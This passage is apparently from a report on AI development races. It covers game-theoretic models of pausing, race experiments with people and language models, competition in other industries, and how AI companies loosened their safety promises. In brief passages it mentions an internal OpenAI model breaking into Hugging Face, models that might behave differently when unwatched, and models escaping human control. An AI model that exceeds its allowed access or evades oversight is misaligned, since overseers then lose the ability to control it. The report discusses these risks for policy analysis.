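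For example, suppose that a firm's own progress adds 20% a year to its profit and its rival's progress takes away 10%. The hazard starts at 5% a year and doubles every year. If the firms can see each other clearly, both stop after two years, when the hazard reaches 20%. But both would rather agree to stop after one year, at a hazard of 10%, because progress by both adds only 10% a year to each firm's profit.

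Slow detection can remove the limit altogether. If B takes a long time to notice that A has stopped, A's technology stands still while B's improves, and B's work keeps the danger alive. When the average delay is long enough, stopping first is never worthwhile and racing forever becomes an equilibrium, which ends in certain disaster. (It isn't the only equilibrium, since the firms might still both stop on the same day.)

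In Fudenberg and Koh's main numerical example, if the unit of time is a year, the average delay has to exceed 15 years before this happens. The firms tolerate such a long delay because each year of further development carries a 63% chance of disaster. If that chance were 45% (a hazard rate of 0.6 a year instead of 1), the limit would be seven years.

When the firms detect each other's moves faster than that, both eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would rather stop second and gain some ground in the meantime, so both keep going for a while. Faster detection leaves less to gain by continuing, so they stop closer to the original limit.

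### When rivals don't trust each other

So far each firm has been certain that its rival would stop once it saw that stopping made sense. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be of a type that never stops, and they measure trust by the probability that it isn't. With the same numbers and an average detection delay of two years, their formulas give three levels of trust:

- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
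- Between 9% and 17%, two willing firms can both stop immediately if each expects the other to do so, but they can also race forever.
- Above 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival seems likely to hold out, so an endless race between two willing firms becomes less probable as trust grows. At 50% trust its probability is at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low only because the danger in the example is so high. A firm that expects disaster within a year or two has little to lose by slowing down in the hope that its rival will too.

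When firms partly distrust each other, quicker detection can first rule out an early stop and then, as it gets quicker still, make one possible again. The table shows what each course of action is worth to a firm when trust is 10%, in multiples of its current annual profit. The values for keeping to the plan and waiting for proof are based on a willing rival stopping today, while those for stopping first and racing forever are based on a willing rival stopping only when it sees the other firm stop.

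| Average delay | Keep to a plan to stop today | Wait for proof that the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.67 | 1.60 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| 12 months | 1.67 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.67 | 1.87 | 1.29 | 1.18 |

If proof that a rival has stopped takes 24 months to arrive, a plan for both firms to stop today can hold. A firm could break the plan by continuing until it has that proof. This would protect it from a rival that never stops, but it would also add to the danger for about two more years, so keeping to the plan is worth slightly more to the firm.

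With a delay of 12 months, the proof arrives sooner and waiting for it becomes the better choice. Both firms wait, so neither stops and the plan fails. One of them could still rescue it by stopping first, but its rival would continue for another year before noticing, and might never stop. That makes stopping first worth less than racing, so both firms race until disaster.

With a delay of six months, the plan to stop on the same day still fails, because a shorter delay makes it more tempting to wait for proof. But a firm that stops first can now expect a willing rival to follow soon, which makes stopping first better than racing forever. In this example, the joint plan fails once the delay drops below about 18 months, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 10 months.

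In issue 468 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark takes *Racing to Ruin* as an argument for sharing information about AI development and building tools to verify it, as states have done in nuclear arms control. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to be verified. The paper's model supports this view if verification is fast or trust is reasonably high. When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm unless someone also arranges for one company to go first.

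### Knowing how close a rival is

A company may also learn how capable its rival is, which affects the race differently from learning whether the rival has slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability could raise the risk of disaster. In their model, with two teams, *µ* = 2 and enmity *e* = 1, the risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when it also knows its rival's. With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, however, knowing the rival's capability lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. In both cases, the risk would be zero if the teams didn't even know their own capability.

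In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) keep most of this model but replace the teams with two states and add luck, so the higher score doesn't always win. How much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning depends on what they call the decisiveness of the race.

If rival states learn that the capability gap between them is wide, the race becomes less intense, because the state that is behind gains little from cutting corners and the leader can be careful without losing. Both states cut back on safety if they learn that the gap is narrow, since a little extra speed might decide who wins. In the extreme case where the stronger performer always wins, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a gap of 0.9 makes the leader completely safe, while a gap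 of 0.09 leaves a 90% chance of disaster.

When luck matters more, cutting corners helps less even in a close race, so the calming effect is stronger overall. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, the two effects balance at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead equal to a tenth of what a team would give up for complete safety wins about 65% of the time. At least when enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities makes races safer below that level of decisiveness and more dangerous above it. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues therefore applies mainly to races that a small lead can settle.

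Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical examples. In October 1957 the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed American leaders that they had underestimated their rival. The United States sped up its delayed satellite program and reached orbit four months later. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil could see how far behind the nuclear powers they were, and chose not to race for a bomb. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

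The missile race fits the model less well. The United States built up its intercontinental missiles in the late 1950s partly because it wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 it found out that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. If learning of a wide gap made rivals slow down, American production should have slowed, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. However, stockpiling a known weapon differs from inventing a new one. The researchers also picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often the model is right.

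*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a model in which a wider gap between rival states lowers the risk when enmity is low. When enmity is high, a wider gap raises the risk, because a state that is far behind may use a technology before it is safe.

Frontier AI companies already know that their systems are close in capability, because they publish test scores and anyone can try their products. Their leads have been brief so far, which suggests that being ahead isn't very decisive yet. If leads begin to compound, publishing scores could become more dangerous.

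### What happens before release

Published scores cover only the models a company chooses to show. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can extend its lead for the whole lag before its rival sees anything. With *g* = 0.5, six months of secrecy gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Its rival may then start racing too, but can't catch up.

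Pacing can withstand longer delays in discovering hidden progress when the hazard is higher. In the example with cutoffs of 2% and 5%, suppose the firms discount the future at 10% a year. If the hazard is 2.1%, just above the level at which pacing becomes worthwhile, pacing holds only if hidden progress comes to light within about five months. At 3%, the limit is about 4.8 years. Above 5%, pacing holds however long progress stays hidden.

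The break-in at Hugging Face by an internal OpenAI model suggests that unreleased models can be dangerous, although Fudenberg and Koh assume they are not. If they are dangerous, a firm that races in secret endangers itself sooner, which gives it some reason to hold back. But its rival and the public face the same danger without knowing about it.

Secrecy may increase as models become better at AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who answered a question about this expected companies to keep models capable of such work internal, and only 20% expected public release. Caution can also lengthen the time between building a model and releasing it. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and a rival couldn't have told from outside whether OpenAI was being careful or secretly racing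 ahead.

An outsider who wanted to check that a company was pacing would therefore have to look inside it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, suggest several things to ask for:

- how internal models differ from public ones, and how they score on tests of AI research and software engineering
- what share of the computing power for running models inside the company goes to internal models
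- what work the models do, and whether they run without human steering for minutes, hours or days
- what proportion of changes to the system that trains frontier models a human expert reviews

Charnock and colleagues propose reporting test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Regular reports would let an inspector estimate how fast capabilities are growing, which a single test can't do. But their list of what to report is meant for judging safety, so checking a company's pace would also require information about its training runs and the computing power it uses for experiments.

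Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing all this could backfire, because news of a large shift of computing power toward internal work could push competitors to do the same. They recommend giving sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality agreements, and publishing only summaries. An inspector could then confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how far it had got. Rivals would have the information that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but not some of the information that intensifies a close race in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

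California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a description of how a model has been used. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither specifies which facts about internal models a company must disclose. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that drug companies, by contrast, must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing.

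Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside the companies could shorten the lag, and name METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI set a small precedent by taking part in a pilot in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. Measuring how fast the companies are moving would take continuous access, probably to more companies than these four.

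### More rivals and less agreement

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms. The argument for an upper limit on the technology also holds for more firms, provided that each sees immediately when another stops. Trust is harder with more firms, because a company that is 90% sure each of five rivals will stop can be only 59% sure that all five will, if it treats their decisions as independent.

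The firms also know exactly how the danger grows, and in the pacing model they can see how far safety has advanced. Real developers disagree about both. If one developer puts the hazard of racing at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the 2% cutoff in the earlier example. The more optimistic firm would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace, so better monitoring wouldn't persuade it to slow down.

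The assumption that risk ends when development stops also matters. If models remain dangerous after everyone has stopped developing them, a firm in *Racing to Ruin* considers only how much further progress would add to the existing danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that a high but constant hazard then can't stop the race, and that greater background danger can even prolong it, because the firms have less future profit to protect.

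## What do experiments and other industries show?

The developers in race models calculate what they stand to gain and act on it. Real people and companies may misjudge the odds, copy each other or worry about their reputation. Researchers have recently run small AI races as experiments, first with people and then with language models. They have also studied competition among garages, hospitals, rating agencies and banks, where the stakes were real but the comparisons are less controlled.

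### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round both players chose at the same moment between Safe, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

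| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **You choose Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Players who won or tied, but not those who lost, could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the player's share of Unsafe choices, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every choice was Unsafe.

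Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 68 each before any setback, but the risk of a setback lowers the average to 61 in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Both players would therefore do slightly better by racing than by staying safe in the 10% group, but much worse in the other two. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would earn only 5.4 points.

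From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. Participants were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, though Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would be. A player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how that player would race. The difference between the 10% group and the others is hard to interpret because the researchers added the 10% group months later, with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

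A rival's last move was a better predictor of players' choices. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%. Part of this effect may come from pairs in which both players were reckless throughout. The analysis that the researchers planned in advance accounts for such differences between pairs, and in it the ratio drops to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

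The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this is statistically significant only if the analysis also accounts for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position and rivals' moves after their original predictions had failed, and they call these results exploratory.

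Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show that people are less careful in a race than they would be alone. It does suggest how a race might keep going. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms hold back because each expects the other to respond to racing by racing too. If people respond to recklessness with recklessness even when they haven't planned to, one careless move may be enough to make both sides reckless.

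### Language models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human average, but its choices were hard to predict from anything in the game, including the rival's last move. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. GPT-5-nano hardly reacted to the risk at all. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most like people in that it responded mainly to its rival. When Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, people's games fell into all eleven,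 while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two.

The prompt could matter more than the model. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking rather than risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, and the researchers report this check only for that model.

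In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time. There was no steady trend in either direction, and the payoffs changed along with the number of players.

Such games can show that an incentive is strong enough to change how strangers behave when they play for 20 minutes with a few pounds at stake. A company has months to decide, staff who may object, and a reputation to lose. Its accidents also hurt other people, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk.

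### Garages and hospitals

New York State licenses private garages to test car emissions and fixes the price of a test, so garages can't win customers by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. A garage's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars fail, so with each extra rival, a garage passes roughly one in every hundred cars that it should have failed.

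Cleaner cars in busy areas do not seem to explain the higher pass rates, because facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. The effect was also confined to cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to cheat by erasing fault codes. For those cars it was 0.25 points per rival, against practically zero for newer ones. Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly to nearby rivals as established ones did. Garages had a motive to pass cars, since an owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the following year, and repairs bring in far more than tests.

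English hospitals competed at fixed prices too, and their patients did better. In 2006 the government began giving patients information about hospital quality and, according to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a choice of five hospitals. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used data from 162 hospitals, each with about 68,000 discharges a year, to compare how outcomes changed where there was more and less potential competition. Where competition was more feasible, patients were less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

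Because prices were fixed, garages and hospitals had to compete for customers in other ways. Hospitals could attract patients by making operations safer, but garages could attract drivers by passing cars that should fail the emissions test, which exposes other people to the exhaust.

An earlier reform suggests that what buyers can observe also matters. In the 1990s English hospitals competed for contracts with local health authorities, on price as well as quality. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition shortened their waiting times, which the buyers could see. But more of their heart attack patients died, and nobody published those death rates at the time. The two reforms also differed in pricing, so better information may not be the only reason their results differed.

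### Ratings paid for by the companies rated

A company that issues bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them, and investors use the rating for free. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated this business until a competitor, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

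*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses differences in how fast the rating agency Fitch grew across industries to study how its rivals responded. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's market share was associated with S&P ratings that were one step higher for about one company in five. The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a safer "investment-grade" rating where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

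Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is that rating agencies benefit from accuracy only slowly. Investors may wait ten or twenty years to find out whether a rating was sound, so an agency is careful only if it expects enough future profit to make its reputation worth protecting. Competition reduces that profit. They cite research in which competition instead improved the work of stock analysts, whose forecasts are soon proved right or wrong and whose income depends on investors.

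In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the finding. They controlled for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. But a study of international companies, summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), found that global agencies inflated ratings more after losing market power. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* found that ratings by S&P and Moody's were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after the smaller agency DBRS did.

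A study from South Korea tests more directly whether it matters that errors stay hidden. Agencies there estimate the value of bonds for financial institutions. Aobdia, Kim and Stice (2024), in *Economic Consequences of Bias in Fair Value Accounting*, found that the estimates became more inflated after a new agency entered the market. The overvaluation was worse for bonds that nobody was trading, which had no market price to compare with the estimate.

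### Banks with insured depositors

Most depositors can't judge how risky their bank is, and deposit insurance gives them little reason to try. Michael Keeley argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) that American banks used to be careful because limits on competition made a banking licence valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it. As governments removed those limits, banks had less to lose. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital against losses and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that those depositors considered them safer.

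Boyd and De Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, replied that a bank with few competitors also charges more for loans, and that borrowers who owe more interest take bigger gambles, so competition could make banks safer. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, pointed out that cheaper loans also leave a bank with less income to cover its losses. In their model, the risk of failure can fall and then rise as more banks enter.

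### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to a new Airbus model, the A320neo, and decided to update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The updated plane was called the 737 MAX. Airlines wanted a plane that their 737 pilots could fly without extra simulator training, and Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX turned out to require that training.

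The MAX had larger engines that changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) concluded that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and protect the 737 MAX's schedule, and that Boeing had withheld crucial information from its regulator, its customers and pilots. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the aircraft's MCAS flight-control software in a simulator, and he called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents reported possible undue pressure.

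A single case can't show how often competition does this, and Boeing had only one large rival. Flying has also become far safer over decades of fierce competition. Crashes are public, independent investigators publish the causes, and every manufacturer has to follow the same rules.

### Visible and hidden quality

One explanation for much of this evidence is that competition improves a quality when buyers can see it and suffer themselves when it is poor, but lowers it when buyers can't see it or the harm falls on someone else.

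| | Could buyers see the quality? | Who suffered when it was poor? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals after 2006 | Partly, from published information | Patients | Better |
| Heart attack care in the 1990s | No | Patients | Worse |
| Emissions tests | Yes, but drivers preferred leniency | People breathing the air | Worse |
| Bond ratings | Only years later | Investors | Worse, but disputed |
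| Bank safety | Hardly | Mostly the deposit insurer | Disputed |
| 737 MAX software | No | Passengers and crew, then Boeing | Worse, according to the House committee |

The explanation fails in some cases. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which insurance companies' credit ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market that one agency had controlled. The debate about banks shows that competition can also change how risky the customers are, regardless of what those customers can see. Emissions tests on newer cars stayed honest although the harm still fell on others, so a rule that is hard to cheat can be enough. In the race experiment, players could see the risk on the screen, and it threatened only the player who took it. People in the 90% group still chose Unsafe more than half the time, so a large enough prize can outweigh a risk that people see and bear themselves.

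Competition should reduce some AI risks but not others. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer notices and may switch to another product, so such failures should become rarer. The same goes for a driverless car that injures its passengers.

Customers mostly can't detect the dangers that matter most for control of AI systems, or have little reason to pay to prevent them. A customer can't tell whether a model that behaves well in tests would also do so when nobody is watching, and the developer may not know either. As with a bond rating, they may find out only after years of good results. Safeguards against misuse resemble emissions tests. They protect strangers from hackers or terrorists, but an honest customer sees only that the model sometimes refuses a harmless request, and a rival can win that customer by being more lenient. A catastrophe would hurt customers too,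 but one customer's choice of product hardly changes its likelihood, so few will pay more to prevent it.

Governments can make some of these risks visible to customers, as England did when it gave patients information about hospitals. Much depends on who supplies the information. If an AI company picked and paid its own auditor, and other auditors were competing for the work, the auditor would have the same reason to be lenient as a rating agency.

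## Has competition weakened AI companies' safety promises?

Customers can't easily check how carefully a company develops its models, so the leading companies have published promises about it. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by October 2025 thirteen organisations had one. Each company wrote its own and can revise it. Anthropic has since dropped its best-known promise, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready, and gave competition as a main reason. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have added clauses that let their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

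Competition explains much of this, but not all. The companies also found dangers harder to measure than they had expected. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned training run of one kind on hold because its security wasn't good enough.

### A promise to stop

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each higher level required stricter protection against theft and misuse.

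Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever it couldn't meet the requirements for a model's level. It promised to test for danger at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, describes the company as adopting the policy "unilaterally" and calls the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

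Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could relax its requirements if society's defences improved, but not because another company had released a dangerous model. If other models pose a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but Anthropic would consult governments first.

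### How the promise changed

Anthropic first weakened this position in October 2024, thirteen months after adopting it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But the exception, previously limited to a rogue state in an emergency, now covered any developer. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

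The larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced the general promise to pause with promises that depend on competitors:

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards aren't ready for a more dangerous model | Pause training or delay release | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safeguards that it can't yet match |
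| Competitors' models are dangerous too | No reason to relax | Can be part of the case for going ahead, if Anthropic explains its reasoning and its board approves |
| Safeguards for later, more capable models | Define level 4 before training a level 3 model | Recommend them to the whole industry, without promising to adopt them alone |

Both conditions for a delay are narrow. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first condition also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Leads in this industry have recently lasted about three months at most, so this condition may seldom apply. The second requires strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor that has such a model or soon will.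 Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

A third promise is to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard if doing so would cost no more than it cost the rival, though this does not necessarily include delaying anything. By July 2026, Anthropic had also added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, wording that leaves the decision to the company (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, 2026).

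In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, point out that Anthropic's starting position has reversed. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, but Williams and Freund also stress that it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

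A conditional promise can be at least as good as an unconditional one. As in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the prospect that Anthropic will stop holding back may keep a rival careful, but only if each company can see what the other is doing. Anthropic's promises about matching its competitors depend on evidence it may never get.

### Why match a careless rival?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) added a clause about rivals to the first version, from 2023. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause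 still drew criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks.

Google DeepMind has changed its position on whether its safety commitments depend on its rivals. Its first framework, in 2024, didn't mention rivals' models. In February 2025 it wrote that whether it adopted the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but kept a provision that it may adjust a model's protection against theft if the model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. It also wrote that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

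*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), GovAI's study of thirteen safety frameworks, found that at least six companies explicitly or implicitly compared their own risk with that of competitors' models. Three of the six, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, use vaguer wording. Amazon, for instance, asks whether a model gives dangerous help beyond what "other publicly available research or existing tools" provide, which may or may not include rivals' models. All six adopted such wording between October 2024 and April 2025. They may have copied each other or responded separately to the same pressure.

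The clauses are based on the idea of marginal risk, the amount of risk that one model adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival has released a model that will help anyone design a biological weapon. A terrorist whom your model refuses can use the rival's. Your safeguards still cost money and turn away some honest biologists, but they no longer prevent an attack, so you could spend the money on something more useful.

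Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. Comparing a new model with what people could do in 2023, for example, shows how much AI has added to the danger. But they object to using a competitor's latest model as the baseline. They note that an aircraft company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### Where the reasoning breaks down

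To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would add little risk. Companies struggle to establish whether even their own models are dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with level 3 protections although it hadn't determined whether the model needed them. Judging a rival's safeguards is harder still, because companies keep some of them secret and testing the finished product won't reveal all of them. A company under competitive pressure also has a motive to underrate the safeguards it can't see.

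Even with perfect information, a second unguarded model can add to the danger. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and 60 of them know about one company's unguarded model and can run it. If a rival drops its safeguards too, it may help the other 40. It may also help some of the first 60, because two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone.

The argument hardly works for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. If a chatbot's advice leads to the death of one user in a million, a rival with 10 million users will cause ten deaths, and a company with 100 million users that copies the rival's lax safeguards will cause another 100. Williams and colleagues give suicide and bad health advice as examples of such harm.

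The same applies to losing control of AI systems. If each unsafe model has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2% with two models and almost 6% with six. Escaped models might also interact and make each other more dangerous.

Small concessions can add up. If six companies each relax their safeguards enough to raise the total risk by 10%, the increases compound to 77%, although each company could truthfully call its own contribution modest.

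A single careless company could also lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Imagine a scale on which two careful companies' safeguards score 80 and a careless rival's score 50. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the careful companies may drop to 51 if they judge that this adds little risk, but no lower, because they must stay above the rival. But suppose one of them can't see some of the rival's safeguards, estimates the rival's score at 30, and drops to 31. It is now the least careful of the three, and the others may drop to 32. OpenAI's fourth condition therefore limits the damage from one careless company only if the companies judge each other's safeguards correctly.

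A company that lowers its safeguards may be held liable for the harm that results. It would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because it had once guarded against it. Showing that the harm would have happened anyway might not protect the company either. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a miner who worked at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to make him ill. Precautions at one mine wouldn't have prevented his illness, but courts in some countries would still hold every mine liable.

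### Was competition the cause?

Much of the evidence about Anthropic comes from the company itself. It attributes the 2026 rewrite to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

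Anthropic gave other reasons too. In a post explaining the new version, Anthropic (2026) reports that its danger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

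Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act by the time models became this capable. Instead, American politics turned toward competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models may also be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND says its highest level of protection against theft, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

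These reasons are linked to competition. A company without rivals would also have struggled to measure danger and keep out state hackers, but a long pause would mainly have delayed its work. With rivals a few months behind, a company that paused for as long could lose its position in the market. Regulation that bound every developer would have removed that disadvantage, so weak regulation helps explain why competition had so much influence.

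Anthropic changed its promise because it expected other developers not to be careful, although no careless rival had forced it to. In February 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In the coordination game, expecting others to be careless is enough to make a developer choose speed.

It is uncertain whether a lone pause would make the world less safe. When one of the three labs in Gan's model slowed down drastically on its own, the risk of catastrophe still fell from 75% to 57%. But those labs were identical, whereas Anthropic assumes that the developers who would take the lead are less careful than it is. It also assumes that it must stay near the front to do useful safety research. Both assumptions may be right, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing them.

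Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's justification. They doubt that it would ever have paused under the old policy, and they prefer an honest weak promise to a strong one that the company wouldn't keep. But they think the change gives up a warning that could have prompted governments to act. A pause would have been credible because it would have required a sacrifice, while a report in which Anthropic calls the risk high and then defends releasing the model will probably attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic's example. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

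### Thresholds that moved

Strict promises can also distort a company's judgement about its own models. If finding that a model is dangerous would trigger a long pause, the company has a strong reason to avoid that finding. According to Williams and Freund, this was part of Anthropic's case for dropping the promise.

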